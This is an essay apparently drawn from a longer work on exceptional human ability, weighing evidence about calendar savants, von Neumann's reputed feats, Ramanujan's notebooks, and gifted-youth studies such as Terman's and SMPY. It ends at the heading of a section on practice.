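Some people can name the weekday of almost any date. Savants are the best-known examples, but the arithmetic is simple because only remainders after division by seven matter. For example, the weekday of 20 July 1969 can be worked out from the fact that 1900 began on a Monday. Each ordinary year moves the weekday forward by one day and each leap year by two, so 69 years with 17 leap days move it by 86 days. That is 12 weeks and two days, so 1969 began on a Wednesday. 20 July is 200 days later, or 28 weeks and four days, which makes it a Sunday. Experts know the figures for each month by heart, and the calendar repeats every 400 years.

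Minati and Sigala studied YV, a sociable man of 30 with a postgraduate education and no sign of autism, who can give the weekday for up to 93 dates a minute. He uses about four additions and three divisions for each date. When he had to judge whether dates fell on a Monday, he was right 97% of the time for dates close to the present and 77% of the time for distant ones, where guessing would give 50%. Minati and Sigala infer that he remembers much about familiar years and calculates the others. Shukla, who also used a method that anyone can learn, named 100 weekdays in a minute at the 2024 World Cup.

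Most calendar savants can't explain how they match dates to weekdays. They probably pick up the patterns by spending a lot of time with calendars, but it is still remarkable that some can do this with a low IQ.

Recognising prime numbers, which have no factors except themselves and 1, is harder. The obvious method is to divide by every prime up to the number's square root. This takes up to 168 divisions for a six-digit number, 9,592 for a ten-digit number and 455 million for a 20-digit number. *A specific calculating ability (1998)* describes tests of a savant with a low IQ who could recognise primes. Earlier researchers suspected that the savant used this method.

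The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a much more extreme case in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). He wrote that twins living in an institution, who were calendar calculators but could not do simple sums, exchanged six-digit primes for pleasure. When he joined in using a book of primes, they moved on to longer numbers, eventually reaching 20 digits. Sacks said he could not check the longest ones because his book stopped at ten digits.

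In 2007 Makoto Yamaguchi published doubts about Sacks's story of the twins, including whether the book of primes he described could have existed. There are about 455 million primes of up to ten digits, which would fill about 455,000 pages at 1,000 to a page. Sacks may have misremembered the book, but then we don't know which of the twins' numbers he checked. In December 2025 the journalist Rachel Aviv reported in The New Yorker that Sacks had admitted in his private journals to inventing details in his case histories. Other people's results make the twins' calendar skill believable, but the only evidence for their 20-digit primes is Sacks's story, which is too unreliable to show what a human brain can do.

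### Does calculating take high intelligence?

Gauss, Leonhard Euler and John von Neumann were all fast calculators as well as great mathematicians. But most first-rate mathematicians are no better at mental arithmetic than a good accountant, according to The New York Review of Books. Dead Reckonings (2008) sorts famous calculators by apparent intelligence, based on a rough reading of Smith's book. It lists Bidder, Klein and Devi as exceptional, three others as low, and Colburn and Dase among the average.

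We can't use this list to judge how closely calculating ability is related to general intelligence (g). Most of the people on it never took an intelligence test, and calculators with little education were more likely to become famous because the contrast amazed audiences. The few test results are also mixed. YV scored 157 on a pattern-reasoning test where the average was about 98, but some savants with low IQs calculate very well.

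Jensen found that Devi's reaction times in simple tasks were ordinary compared with those of students and older adults. He attributed her superior digit span to her knowledge of numbers. In his 1990 paper he concluded that her skill depended mostly on facts and methods stored in long-term memory, and that the motivation to practise probably mattered more than g. The results don't justify Warne's stronger claim that she had "ordinary cognitive machinery", because reaction times are only loosely related to intelligence and Jensen never gave her a full IQ test. She may have been much more intelligent than average.

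Jensen's narrower conclusion is convincing because the other cases support it. Gamm was poor at school arithmetic and Aitken was unexceptional until he was 13, and both became outstanding after years of practice. High intelligence probably helps a person discover methods as good as Aitken's, but it is less important for using them, since competitors can now learn cross multiplication from someone else.

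## How far can we trust stories about geniuses?

Psychologists timed Shakuntala Devi and recorded Alexander Aitken as they calculated, but none is known to have tested John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-born mathematician most often cited as proof of how capable a human mind can be. His reputation comes partly from his published work and his colleagues' testimony, which are fairly good evidence, and partly from stories about his childhood and his memory, most of which are weaker evidence.

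### What his colleagues saw

Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos when the first atomic bombs were built, wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated "a species superior to that of man". *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), the obituary in Life magazine, quotes the remark along with Edward Teller's joke that von Neumann was a rare mathematician who could "descend to the level of the physicist". The physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend since their schooldays, had known Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein. He wrote in his memoirs, in a passage reproduced in *On John von Neumann*, that none of them had a mind "as quick and acute" as von Neumann's, and that he had often said so in front of them and nobody had disagreed.

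Although friends are generous, especially in obituaries, these friends knew many of the ablest scientists of the century and could compare him with them. They kept praising his speed.

Paul Halmos, once von Neumann's assistant, gives a modest first-hand example in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973). During a lecture, von Neumann stopped to check whether four theoretical possibilities could all occur. It took him two seconds, while Halmos and others in the audience, who knew the subject, needed about ten.

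Wigner told a more impressive story in a 1984 interview for Princeton University's *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (1985). He had mentioned a new theorem to von Neumann but hadn't read its proof. Von Neumann asked whether he knew six other theorems, and Wigner knew three. Von Neumann then gave him a proof that used those three but not the others. Finding such a proof took more than a good memory, and Wigner was well qualified to judge it.

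### What he did

Von Neumann's work is easier to check. Halmos counts over 150 papers, about 60 of them in pure mathematics, 20 in physics and 60 in applied mathematics. At 20 von Neumann published the definition of ordinal numbers that mathematicians still use. Ordinal numbers extend counting to infinite collections. In 1928 he proved the minimax theorem, the foundation of game theory. It covers a large class of two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result however well the opponent plays, and the two guarantees match. He also put quantum mechanics on a rigorous footing and, partly with F. J. Murray, developed the theory of what are now called von Neumann algebras. Halmos thought this last work might be remembered longest.

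His claim to have invented the "von Neumann architecture", in which a computer keeps its program and data in the same memory, is weaker. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, recounts the history in *John von Neumann Shot Lightning From His Arse*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert were already planning such a machine when von Neumann wrote a report on it. Herman Goldstine, a mathematician serving in the army, circulated the report with only von Neumann's name on it. Mauchly complained that von Neumann had merely been "rephrasing our logic". Hoel later accepted that von Neumann had probably contributed at least one new element of the design.

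### Dividing at six

Hoel mainly argues that the most famous stories about von Neumann's mind grew from misreadings and embellishments. In one story, von Neumann could divide one eight-digit number by another in his head at the age of six. Hoel traces Wikipedia's version to a popular 2007 book by Harry Henderson, who he thinks misremembered a line in Norman Macrae's biography. Macrae was writing about the adult von Neumann doing multiplication, and called the description "half wrong". The blogger Scott Alexander objected, in a comment on The Intrinsic Perspective, that Henderson was repeating Halmos, who had told the story in 1973 and gave von Neumann's age as six.

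Both accounts date the story too late. Blair printed it in February 1957, less than three weeks after von Neumann died, so Hoel is wrong about its origin. He is probably still right to reject it, because Blair named no source and was careless with checkable facts. Blair wrote that von Neumann was 23 when he wrote his book on quantum mechanics, but it came out when von Neumann was 28. Halmos warned that many of the stories he repeated were "undocumented and unverifiable". A reader of Hoel's essay also found a passage in Macrae in which the lightning calculator is von Neumann's grandfather, who multiplied huge numbers in his head, and the six-year-old von Neumann checked the answers "laboriously" with pencil and paper.

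The story is also too vague to test, because nobody recorded how precise von Neumann's answer was supposed to have been. Dividing one eight-digit number by another gives at most one digit before the decimal point. A bright child might see that 87,654,321 divided by 12,345,678 is about 7, but working it out to ten decimal places would take ability like Aitken's.

Wigner told Princeton University's interviewer that he once gave the adult von Neumann two five-digit numbers to multiply mentally. Von Neumann went to a corner, mumbled for about five minutes and came back with the wrong answer. The problem takes 25 one-digit multiplications, so he averaged one every 12 seconds, about a fortieth of Aaryan Shukla's speed at the 2024 World Cup. Wigner was 81 and telling a funny story about an old friend, and one attempt doesn't show what von Neumann could have done with practice. But the story makes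 it hard to believe that he could divide eight-digit numbers in his head as a child.

### Any book, word for word

The story about von Neumann's memory for books comes from a named witness, Goldstine, who wrote in 1972 that von Neumann could, "as far as I could tell", quote any book or article word for word after one reading, even years later. Princeton Alumni Weekly (2012) reprints his account of testing this. He asked how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and von Neumann recited the first chapter until Goldstine's party stopped him after ten to fifteen minutes. The story grew as others retold it. Heppenheimer (1990), in *How Von Neumann Showed the Way*, credits von Neumann with a photographic memory holding "the complete texts" of works of literature.

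According to Macrae's biography, von Neumann taught himself the feel of English by reading chosen books with such concentration that he memorized certain passages word for word. Macrae says this is how he could recite Dickens for Goldstine. Hoel concludes that von Neumann had already memorized the passage, so Goldstine had not tested him on a random book. Alexander replies that Macrae describes a general habit and mentions Dickens only because of Goldstine's test, so von Neumann may have known long passages from many other books.

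Alexander is right that the Dickens may not have been unusual, but Goldstine's claim is still poorly supported. On either interpretation, von Neumann had set out to memorise passages, and Goldstine tested him on only one. Goldstine also doesn't mention checking the words against a copy. The recital is good evidence that von Neumann could remember a long passage for many years after studying it, but weak evidence that he could remember books he had read only once.

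### The telephone book

According to Blair, von Neumann could also, by the age of eight, memorise a column of the telephone book on sight and repeat the names, addresses and numbers. Halmos repeated this as something people said, without giving an age. In *Genius from a Different Planet*, Szpiro (2006) enlarged the column to "whole pages" and stated as fact that the child could recite them.

Hoel blames a 1993 book by William Poundstone for turning Halmos's rumour about an adult into a fact about a child. But the story was already about a child in Blair's earlier obituary, so Poundstone's book can't be the origin. Hoel also suggests that the rumour began with von Neumann's joke that he knew all the numbers in the Manhattan telephone book and needed only the names that went with them to do without the book. That is possible, but nobody has shown it.

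The feat isn't impossible. Johannes Mallow memorized 504 digits in five minutes, enough to fill a column of 100 five-digit numbers, though he didn't have to memorize names and addresses as well. But Mallow is a trained memory athlete. To judge the story about von Neumann, we would need to know how long the column was, how long he looked at it and how many mistakes he made.

### How stories improve

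Blair and Halmos both describe a practical joke on von Neumann, and their versions show how much a story can change. In Blair's, a friend spends a week working through a problem, then meets von Neumann at a party and beats him to each step. Von Neumann sulks for weeks. In Halmos's, a young scientist at a weapons testing ground prepares for less than a day and gives von Neumann three cases of a formula to work out. Something like this probably happened, but we can't tell from either version how fast von Neumann was.

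Even an accurate story can make a feat sound harder than it was. Halmos recounts a puzzle in which two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each, and the solver must work out how far a fly travels if it shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The quick solution is that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, and when the questioner guessed that he knew the trick, he said he had simply added up the infinite series of trips.

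This is much easier than it sounds. The fly and the oncoming cyclist approach each other at 25 miles an hour, so they meet after 0.8 hours, when the fly has gone 12 miles. The cyclists are then 4 miles apart, a fifth of the original distance, so each trip is a fifth as long as the one before:

12 + 2.4 + 0.48 + … = 12 / (1 − 1/5) = 15

A good mathematician could do this in a few seconds. Von Neumann may also have been joking.

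He is also said to have beaten his own computer at finding the smallest power of 2 whose fourth digit from the right is 7. Halmos remembered the problem only roughly, but the answer to this version is 2²¹, or 2,097,152. A person can reach it from 1,024 in 11 doublings, and someone who worked with computers might well have known it by heart.

### What survives

Von Neumann's precocity is well documented, even apart from the stories. *Von Neumann, Johann (or John)* notes that by 19 he had published his first paper and other mathematicians regarded him as a professional. Wigner, who met him when he was about 12, remembered that he already had an astonishing grasp of advanced mathematics.

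His memory was also excellent, but uneven. Ulam (1957), a mathematician who had known him for 25 years, called his knowledge of ancient history unbelievably detailed and said he remembered his school Latin and Greek remarkably well. But Macrae says he was bad at recognising faces, and Halmos found that he didn't know some elementary topology familiar to most graduate students.

Hoel and Alexander disagree less than they seem to about how far to trust stories about geniuses. The evidence fits both of their descriptions of von Neumann. Hoel calls him a genius with "a mind like a steel trap". Alexander doubts that von Neumann memorised every book he read, but finds it plausible that he learned long sections of many books and remembered them for decades.

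### Was it the tutors?

Hoel thinks von Neumann's achievements owed more to a near-perfect education than to a superhuman brain. Von Neumann's wealthy family in Budapest employed governesses and tutors, and his father ran mealtimes like seminars. When he went to school at ten, his mathematics teacher, László Rátz, arranged for Michael Fekete, a young university mathematician, to tutor him privately, which Fekete did for eight years. Von Neumann wrote his first paper with Fekete, on Fekete's subject.

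Hoel also corrects the story that another tutor, Gábor Szegő, wept at von Neumann's talent when they first met. Szegő was away at war in 1915 and 1916, so Hoel thinks they met when von Neumann was 15 or 16 and had already been coached for years. Alexander points out that Szegő may still have wept, but if they met that late, the story is weaker evidence of untaught ability.

Rátz arranged the lessons because von Neumann already stood out, which is a problem for Hoel's explanation. This doesn't prove that his talent was inborn, since he had been taught at home before that, but his classmates also came from families that valued education. Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, attended the same school and borrowed books from Rátz. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Eugene Wigner by Thomas S. Kuhn* (1963), he recalled that knowing von Neumann showed him how far he was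 from being a first-rate mathematician. Von Neumann's two brothers grew up in the same household, and neither became a comparable mathematician.

Alexander adds that rich families hired tutors in many cities, and that people call Budapest's schools superb mainly because of their former pupils. A biographer of von Neumann, writing in The New York Review of Books, also concluded that the schools were not the main reason for the city's many outstanding scientists, though he thought the school von Neumann attended had contributed to von Neumann's career.

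The tutoring probably helped him a lot, especially by starting him on mathematical research so early, but it doesn't explain why he went further than others who had many of the same advantages. We can't tell from one life how much was due to talent and how much to teaching, because the most promising pupil also got the most teaching.

### Quick and deep

Not everyone who thought von Neumann had the fastest mind thought he had the greatest. Wigner ranked him above or below Einstein depending on the quality he was judging. He told the American Institute of Physics that von Neumann's brain was a marvel, whereas most scientists he knew, including Einstein, were bright people who stood out for their interest and persistence. But in his memoirs he wrote that Einstein had a deeper understanding than von Neumann and a mind that was "more penetrating and more original".

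Others drew the same distinction. A colleague of both men told Blair that Einstein would think about something for years, while von Neumann solved a problem "right away or not at all". That is an exaggeration, since von Neumann spent years on game theory. Ulam wrote that von Neumann admired people with a gift for guessing new truths, but doubted that his own gift was of the highest degree. Several of von Neumann's best results began with someone else's idea. For example, a remark by Bernard Koopman led him to the first rigorous proof of an ergodic theorem, a result about how a changing system behaves on average over the long run.

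Von Neumann did more than tidy up existing ideas. A mathematically trained reader of Hoel's essay objected that finding the right formal framework is a central part of mathematics, and that Hoel had left out von Neumann's work on operator algebras. But if even his admirers needed at least two scales to compare him with Einstein, calling him the most intelligent person who ever lived doesn't mean much.

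### IQs for the dead

In 1926 the American psychologist Catharine Cox published estimated IQs for 301 eminent people who had lived between 1450 and 1850. She and her colleagues read accounts of each person's early life, estimated a mental age from the person's achievements, and compared it with their actual age. Goethe received the highest estimate, 210.

These numbers partly measure how much biographers wrote down. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son whose childhood left few records, got 105 for his childhood and 150 for his early adulthood. The raters had more evidence about his early adulthood, which probably explains the 45-point difference, rather than a gain in intelligence. Cox knew about the problem and added points to compensate for missing records, but nobody can know how many to add.

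Cox's method also turns doubtful stories into precise figures. Blair and Halmos repeat the claim that von Neumann had mastered calculus by eight. If a typical student does so at 18, that implies an IQ of 18/8 × 100, or 225. If he actually mastered it at 12, the figure is 150. The 75-point difference depends entirely on an unsourced anecdote, and even a correct age would partly reflect his tutoring. Like Marilyn vos Savant's 228, such a ratio doesn't give a rank in the population. Later lists of the IQs of historical geniuses are usually worse than Cox's, because they rarely show who made the estimates or how.

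### A standard of evidence

For any claimed feat, we should ask who tested it, on what material and under what conditions. The tester should be independent, choose the material and write down the result at the time. If the claim covers a large amount of material, such as the thousands of books Kim Peek was said to have memorized, the tester should choose from it at random. The tester should also record the time allowed, any preparation or aids, and the number of failures, since a person who is remembered for one success may have failed many times.

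| Feat | Who tested it | Material | Conditions and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla multiplies eight-digit numbers | Competition organisers | The same problems for every competitor | Ten minutes; 28 right, 3 wrong |
| Von Neumann multiplies five-digit numbers | Wigner | One pair, chosen by Wigner | About five minutes; wrong |
| Von Neumann recites Dickens | Goldstine | One book, which von Neumann had probably studied | Ten to fifteen minutes; accuracy not recorded |
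| Von Neumann divides eight-digit numbers at six | Nobody named | Unknown | Unknown |
| Von Neumann memorises a telephone column | Nobody named | Unknown | Unknown |

A feat that fails this standard may still have happened, but it can't be used to measure what a human brain can do.

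## Does exceptional ability lead to exceptional creative work?

Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) worked alone for years and rarely wrote down a proof, but he is the best-documented creative outlier because mathematical results, unlike live feats of memory or calculation, can still be checked a century later.

### Ramanujan's notebooks

Ramanujan grew up in Kumbakonam, a town in southern India. At about 15 he got a book by George Carr, a Cambridge examination coach, which listed roughly 5,000 mathematical results with little or no proof. He worked through it by himself and then went beyond it. He neglected his other subjects, lost his college scholarship and failed his examinations, and by 1912 he was a clerk in the port office at Madras. By then he had little formal training but had spent most of a decade practising mathematics.

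In January 1913 Ramanujan sent about 120 results to G. H. Hardy, a leading mathematician at Cambridge. Two of Hardy's colleagues had reportedly already turned him away. Hardy knew some of the results, could prove others only with effort, and had never seen anything like a few of them. He brought Ramanujan to Cambridge in 1914, and they worked together until Ramanujan, who was seriously ill, went home in 1919. He died the next year at 32.

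Their best-known joint work concerns partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The count rises so fast that 200 has almost four trillion. In 1918 Hardy and Ramanujan published a formula whose first approximation is

p(n) ≈ e^(π√(2n/3)) / (4n√3)

where p(n) is the number of partitions of n. For 4 this gives 6.1 instead of 5, and for 200 it is only 3% too high. With a few more terms, they came within 0.004 of the exact count for 200, which is 3,972,999,029,388. Ramanujan also noticed, from a table of these counts, that any number ending in 4 or 9 has a multiple of five partitions. For example, 9 has 30 and 14 has 135. He then proved that this always holds.

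Ramanujan recorded between 3,000 and 4,000 results in his notebooks, mostly before he left India. The American mathematician Bruce Berndt spent about two decades proving them or locating earlier proofs, and found only a handful of serious errors. Hardy guessed that two-thirds of what Ramanujan did in India was already known in Europe. Berndt thinks that is too high for the notebooks, but even on Hardy's estimate they hold more than a thousand new results.

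Ramanujan's worst mistakes were about prime numbers. His formulas for counting them were much less accurate than he thought, because he knew almost nothing about functions of complex numbers, which the subject depends on. A student who had taken a good university course would have avoided these mistakes.

Ramanujan worked on a slate, wiped it clean and copied into his notebooks only the results he believed. We can therefore tell from the notebooks that he was very good at telling true results from false ones, but not how many ideas he tried for each one he kept.

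### Marks out of 100

Hardy once rated mathematicians for natural talent on a scale of 0 to 100, according to the mathematician Paul Erdős. He gave himself 25, his collaborator J. E. Littlewood 30, the German mathematician David Hilbert 80, and Ramanujan 100.

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked physicists on a logarithmic scale, on which each whole step down meant a tenfold greater contribution. He put Newton at 0, Einstein at 0.5, and Bohr, Heisenberg and Dirac at 1. Landau, who won a Nobel Prize, gave himself 2.5 and later improved it to 2. On this scale, Newton contributed about three times as much as Einstein, ten times as much as Dirac and 100 times as much as Landau.

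We can trust the order of these names more than the distances between them. Hardy and Landau were excellent judges, and both saw large gaps among people far above the ordinary professional. But Hardy's scale, which we know only second-hand, has no unit, so a score of 100 against his own 25 doesn't mean four times the talent. Landau's scale has a unit in principle, but nobody can count contributions to physics, and they depend on the period as well as the person. Newton, for example, worked when the basic laws of motion were still undiscovered.

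Examination marks at least have a definite unit. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) recounts the Victorian scientist Francis Galton's finding that, among Cambridge's 40 best mathematics students each year, the top student typically scored about four times as much as the lowest. But a 44-hour examination on a set syllabus is a poor test of originality, and the mathematician G. H. Hardy came only fourth in his year.

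### Terman's missing laureates

To find out how often exceptional ability leads to exceptional work, researchers have to choose able people before anyone knows how they will turn out. They can't learn this from Ramanujan's life, because he became known for being exceptional.

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began the first large study of children with high IQs in the early 1920s. He selected 1,528 children, most with IQs of about 140 or more, and followed them through life. They did well, and 27% of the men earned doctorates. But none won a Nobel Prize, and Terman's team had tested and rejected two boys who later did, the physicists William Shockley and Luis Alvarez.

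The absence of Nobel laureates among the 1,528 children Terman studied is weaker evidence against IQ tests than it looks. Critics often cite it as proof that the tests can't find genius, but only about one American in a million of that generation won a Nobel Prize in science. Even if every winner had come from the top 1% in IQ, a member of that group would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, and Terman could have expected 0.15 laureates in his study. Finding none was the most likely result whether or not IQ mattered.

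The two rejections do show a weakness in his test, which was highly verbal. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) argue in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that a test of mathematical reasoning would undoubtedly have identified both boys. Their claim is plausible but too confident, since neither boy took such a test.

### One in 10,000

Julian Stanley's talent searches, which gave the SAT to 12-year-olds, grew into the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. The study has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups. The most able group consists of children in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning.

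Kell and colleagues traced 320 of them to the age of 38, using an earlier survey and internet searches. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, repeated the exercise with 259 equally able people whom a separate talent search at Duke University had found. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, set the results side by side:

| Achievement | Stanley's group (320 people, age 38) | Duke group (259 people, age 40) |
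|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including law and medicine | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| At least one book | 3% | 2% |

About 2% of American adults have a doctorate and 1% have a patent, so both groups did far better than the general population. Because the replication used different people from a different search, it strengthens the evidence for the general result. It gives less support to the exact percentages, since the Duke group was ahead in publications but behind on almost every other measure.

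The percentages aren't exact, even for Stanley's group. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues surveyed 380 of its members for *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (2006) and found that 52%, or about 199, had doctorates. Kell and colleagues counted 142 among their 320, or 44%. If those 320 people were all among the 380, about 57 of the other 60 must have had doctorates, which is hard to believe. The researchers probably treated missing answers differently. Either percentage is more than 20 times the national rate.

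The same survey compared the talent-search group with 586 people who had been first- or second-year students at America's best graduate schools of science, mathematics and engineering. By their mid-thirties, similar proportions of both groups held tenured or tenure-track posts at the 50 highest-ranked universities. One test at age 12 had therefore identified future professors about as well as graduate admissions committees had when the students were in their early twenties. But 27% of the graduate students had patents, compared with 15% of the talent-search group. When the researchers left out people chosen for their verbal scores, the talent-search figure rose only to 19%.

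Some members of Stanley's study became eminent. Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?* names Terence Tao, who scored 800 on both parts of the SAT at 11 and won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, at 31. Most members did not become eminent. Three-quarters of the 320 had no peer-reviewed publication by 38, and the median income at 33 was $80,000 among those who reported one. Many had successful careers as doctors, lawyers and managers, or in other jobs where original work isn't expected.

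Among those who did create things, a few people accounted for much of the total, even though the group had been chosen for nearly equal and extreme scores. One person made 500 of the group's 872 musical productions. Three people made 100 software contributions each, while the median among the 68 contributors was three. Seven people had received 77% of the grant money. These counts don't measure how important each piece of software was, but they resemble the lopsided totals that Shockley found in laboratories.

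These studies can't show what people would achieve through ability alone. The children took the test because someone had noticed them, and 95% of the 320 then skipped grades, took college courses early or accelerated their education in some other way. Lubinski and Benbow believe such opportunities improved the children's later careers. If so, part of the difference between these people and the general public comes from the help they received.

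### Is an IQ of 120 enough?

According to the threshold hypothesis, higher ability improves achievement only up to a point, usually put at an IQ of 120. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams describes the idea as popular but probably false. About 1 person in 11 scores 120 or higher, so if the hypothesis were true, millions of people would have all the ability that the best scientists need.

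It is hard to test fairly whether exceptional ability leads to exceptional creative work. A study needs many very able people, a test difficult enough to tell them apart, achievements rare enough to distinguish them later, and decades of follow-up. Studies without these features may find no effect only because everyone reaches the top of the scale.

Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 members of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their combined SAT scores at 13. Over 25 years later, the top quarter had achieved more than the bottom quarter. Riot IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?* gives the top quarter's figures relative to the bottom quarter as 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents, 2.31 for incomes in the top 5%, and between 4.5 and 5 for literary or scientific publications.

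These figures are odds ratios, but Riot IQ reads them as how many times more likely the top quarter was to succeed. That reading exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. If 20% of the bottom quarter earned doctorates, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.56 gives the top quarter odds of 0.89, or a 47% chance. The top quarter would then be 2.4 times as likely to earn a doctorate, not 3.56 times. Patents and publications are rarer, so their odds ratios are closer to the ratios of the probabilities.

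Doctorates were also more common among people selected for higher ability. About 30% of those in the top 1 in 200 earned one, compared with about 50% of those in the top 1 in 10,000. These cutoffs correspond to IQs of roughly 139 and 156, both well above the supposed threshold.

High scores also help children get into better universities, which use similar tests to choose their students. An able child might therefore earn more patents later because of the university's advantages rather than greater ability. Lubinski and Benbow report that the differences remained when researchers compared people with similar degrees from universities of similar standing. That makes the explanation less likely, though it doesn't rule out differences in family background or ambition.

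The hypothesis is therefore wrong about doctorates, patents and publications. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) reasonably concludes that high ability is necessary but not sufficient for success in science, and that more ability keeps helping far beyond the average scientist's level. Nobody has tested whether it keeps helping for work as original as Ramanujan's. Such work is too rare to appear often among a few hundred people, and even the SAT's maximum score was too low to distinguish well among the ablest. The 21 members of the ablest group who went on to advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics at age 12.

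### The Swedish plateau

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to contradict these results. It compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the ability test given to military conscripts. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, equal to an IQ of 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than men who earned slightly less.

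Keuschnigg and colleagues found a weaker plateau for occupational prestige. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability, according to Linköping University (2023). The researchers had expected something like this because, according to theories of social inequality, family background and cumulative advantage matter most at the top.

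The Finnish economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland, which also tested its conscripts. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports that the two countries' results looked alike for the lower 90% of earners, but above that, average ability in Finland rose more and more steeply with earnings. The top 1% of earners had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles higher than the average for men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

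*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) extended the comparison to Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country, and again found no plateau. The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, according to the abstract that the economist Tyler Cowen posted in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden tried less hard on the test, which they took before their service began. The plateau looks more like something peculiar to the Swedish data than a general rule, because the other two countries don't show it and their samples are much larger.

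Even if the result is real, it is weak evidence about exceptional ability. Both armies graded recruits from 1 to 9, and the highest grade is meant to cover the top 4%, so a man who barely reached it got the same grade as the ablest man in 10,000. Income is also a poor measure of creative work, since a banker usually earns more than a mathematician.

The Swedish study also measured how able high earners were, rather than how much able people earned. Suppose 5% of 100 exceptionally able men reach the top income bracket, compared with 1% of 10,000 fairly able men. The bracket then contains five exceptionally able men and 100 fairly able ones. Their average ability is modest, even though the exceptionally able men were five times as likely to get there.

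### Why eminence is so rare

About 800,000 people in the world are in the top 1 in 10,000 for any given ability. They can't all become famous for it, because fame, like IQ, is largely a matter of rank. But rank doesn't explain why most of them don't produce even a minor original work.

Many people with exceptional ability are interested in something other than creative work. In one group from Stanley's study, 563 people took tests of spatial ability as well as the SAT. By age 48, 160 of them (28%) had a patent or a refereed publication. People with stronger verbal than spatial ability tended to publish in the humanities and social sciences, while those with patents tended to have stronger spatial than verbal ability. Mathematical, verbal and spatial ability together explained 18% of the variation in which kind of work these people did. Makel and colleagues conclude that even profoundly gifted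 people mainly do what they are best at, and for many of them that isn't research or art.

Exceptionally able people also differ greatly in how much they work. Men in the most able group averaged 47.8 hours a week in their early thirties, with a standard deviation of 11.2 hours. A man one standard deviation above the average therefore worked about 22 hours a week more than a man one below it, which would add up to more than 20,000 hours over 20 years. The extra hours probably made some difference to success, but Lubinski and colleagues had too few people in each occupation to test this.

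The effect of opportunity is easier to see, because women's opportunities changed sharply during the 20th century. In Terman's study, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. Among people whom Stanley selected in the 1970s, also from about the top 1%, the figures were 28% and 24%. Universities and employers had become much more willing to accept gifted women in those 50 years, and nothing suggests that gifted girls' ability rose enough to explain the increase. Opportunity mattered for Ramanujan too. He had already filled remarkable notebooks, but he might have remained a clerk if Hardy had put his letter aside.

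If achievement requires several of these things at once, as in Shockley's multiplicative model, few people will have them all. Suppose one able person in ten has a strong interest in original work, one in ten has enough drive, and one in ten has the right opportunity. If the three are unrelated, only one in 1,000 has all three, so we shouldn't expect to find one among 320 people, however able they are.

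Dean Keith Simonton, an American psychologist who studies eminent creators, adds the number of attempts. He argues that creators can't reliably tell which of their ideas will succeed, so the number of successes depends mainly on how much they produce:

expected successes = success rate × number of works

On his account, the success rate is roughly the same for prolific and unprolific people, and stays about the same throughout a career. Suppose one paper in 50 becomes important. A scientist who writes ten papers has an 18% chance of at least one important paper, while one who writes 100 has an 87% chance. The second scientist also publishes far more unimportant papers.

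Simonton's rule helps explain why great creators produce so much mediocre work. But it is an incomplete explanation, because some people have much higher success rates than others. The French mathematician Évariste Galois, for example, died at 20 and left only about 60 pages of mathematics, but in them he founded a new branch of algebra. Cumulative advantage also contributes, because early success makes further attempts easier.

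Many able people would go unrecognised because of luck, even if they had everything else. *Talent vs Luck* (2018) describes a computer simulation in which people with different amounts of talent meet lucky and unlucky events at random. An unlucky event halves a person's capital, and a lucky one doubles it if the person manages to exploit it, which happens with a probability equal to their talent. Talent averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In one run, the most successful person had a talent of 0.6048, almost exactly average, and ended with about 4,000 times the starting capital. Over 10,000 runs, the winners' talent averaged 0.667.

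*Talent vs Luck* concludes that luck matters more than talent for reaching the very top. Its simulation can't establish that about real careers, because its designers decided in advance how much talent would count. Even under their rules, talent helps a good deal. The winners' average and spread imply that a person with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to finish first as a person with a talent of 0.6. The winner is usually moderately talented because moderately talented people are much more common than highly talented ones.

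## How much of top performance comes from practice?

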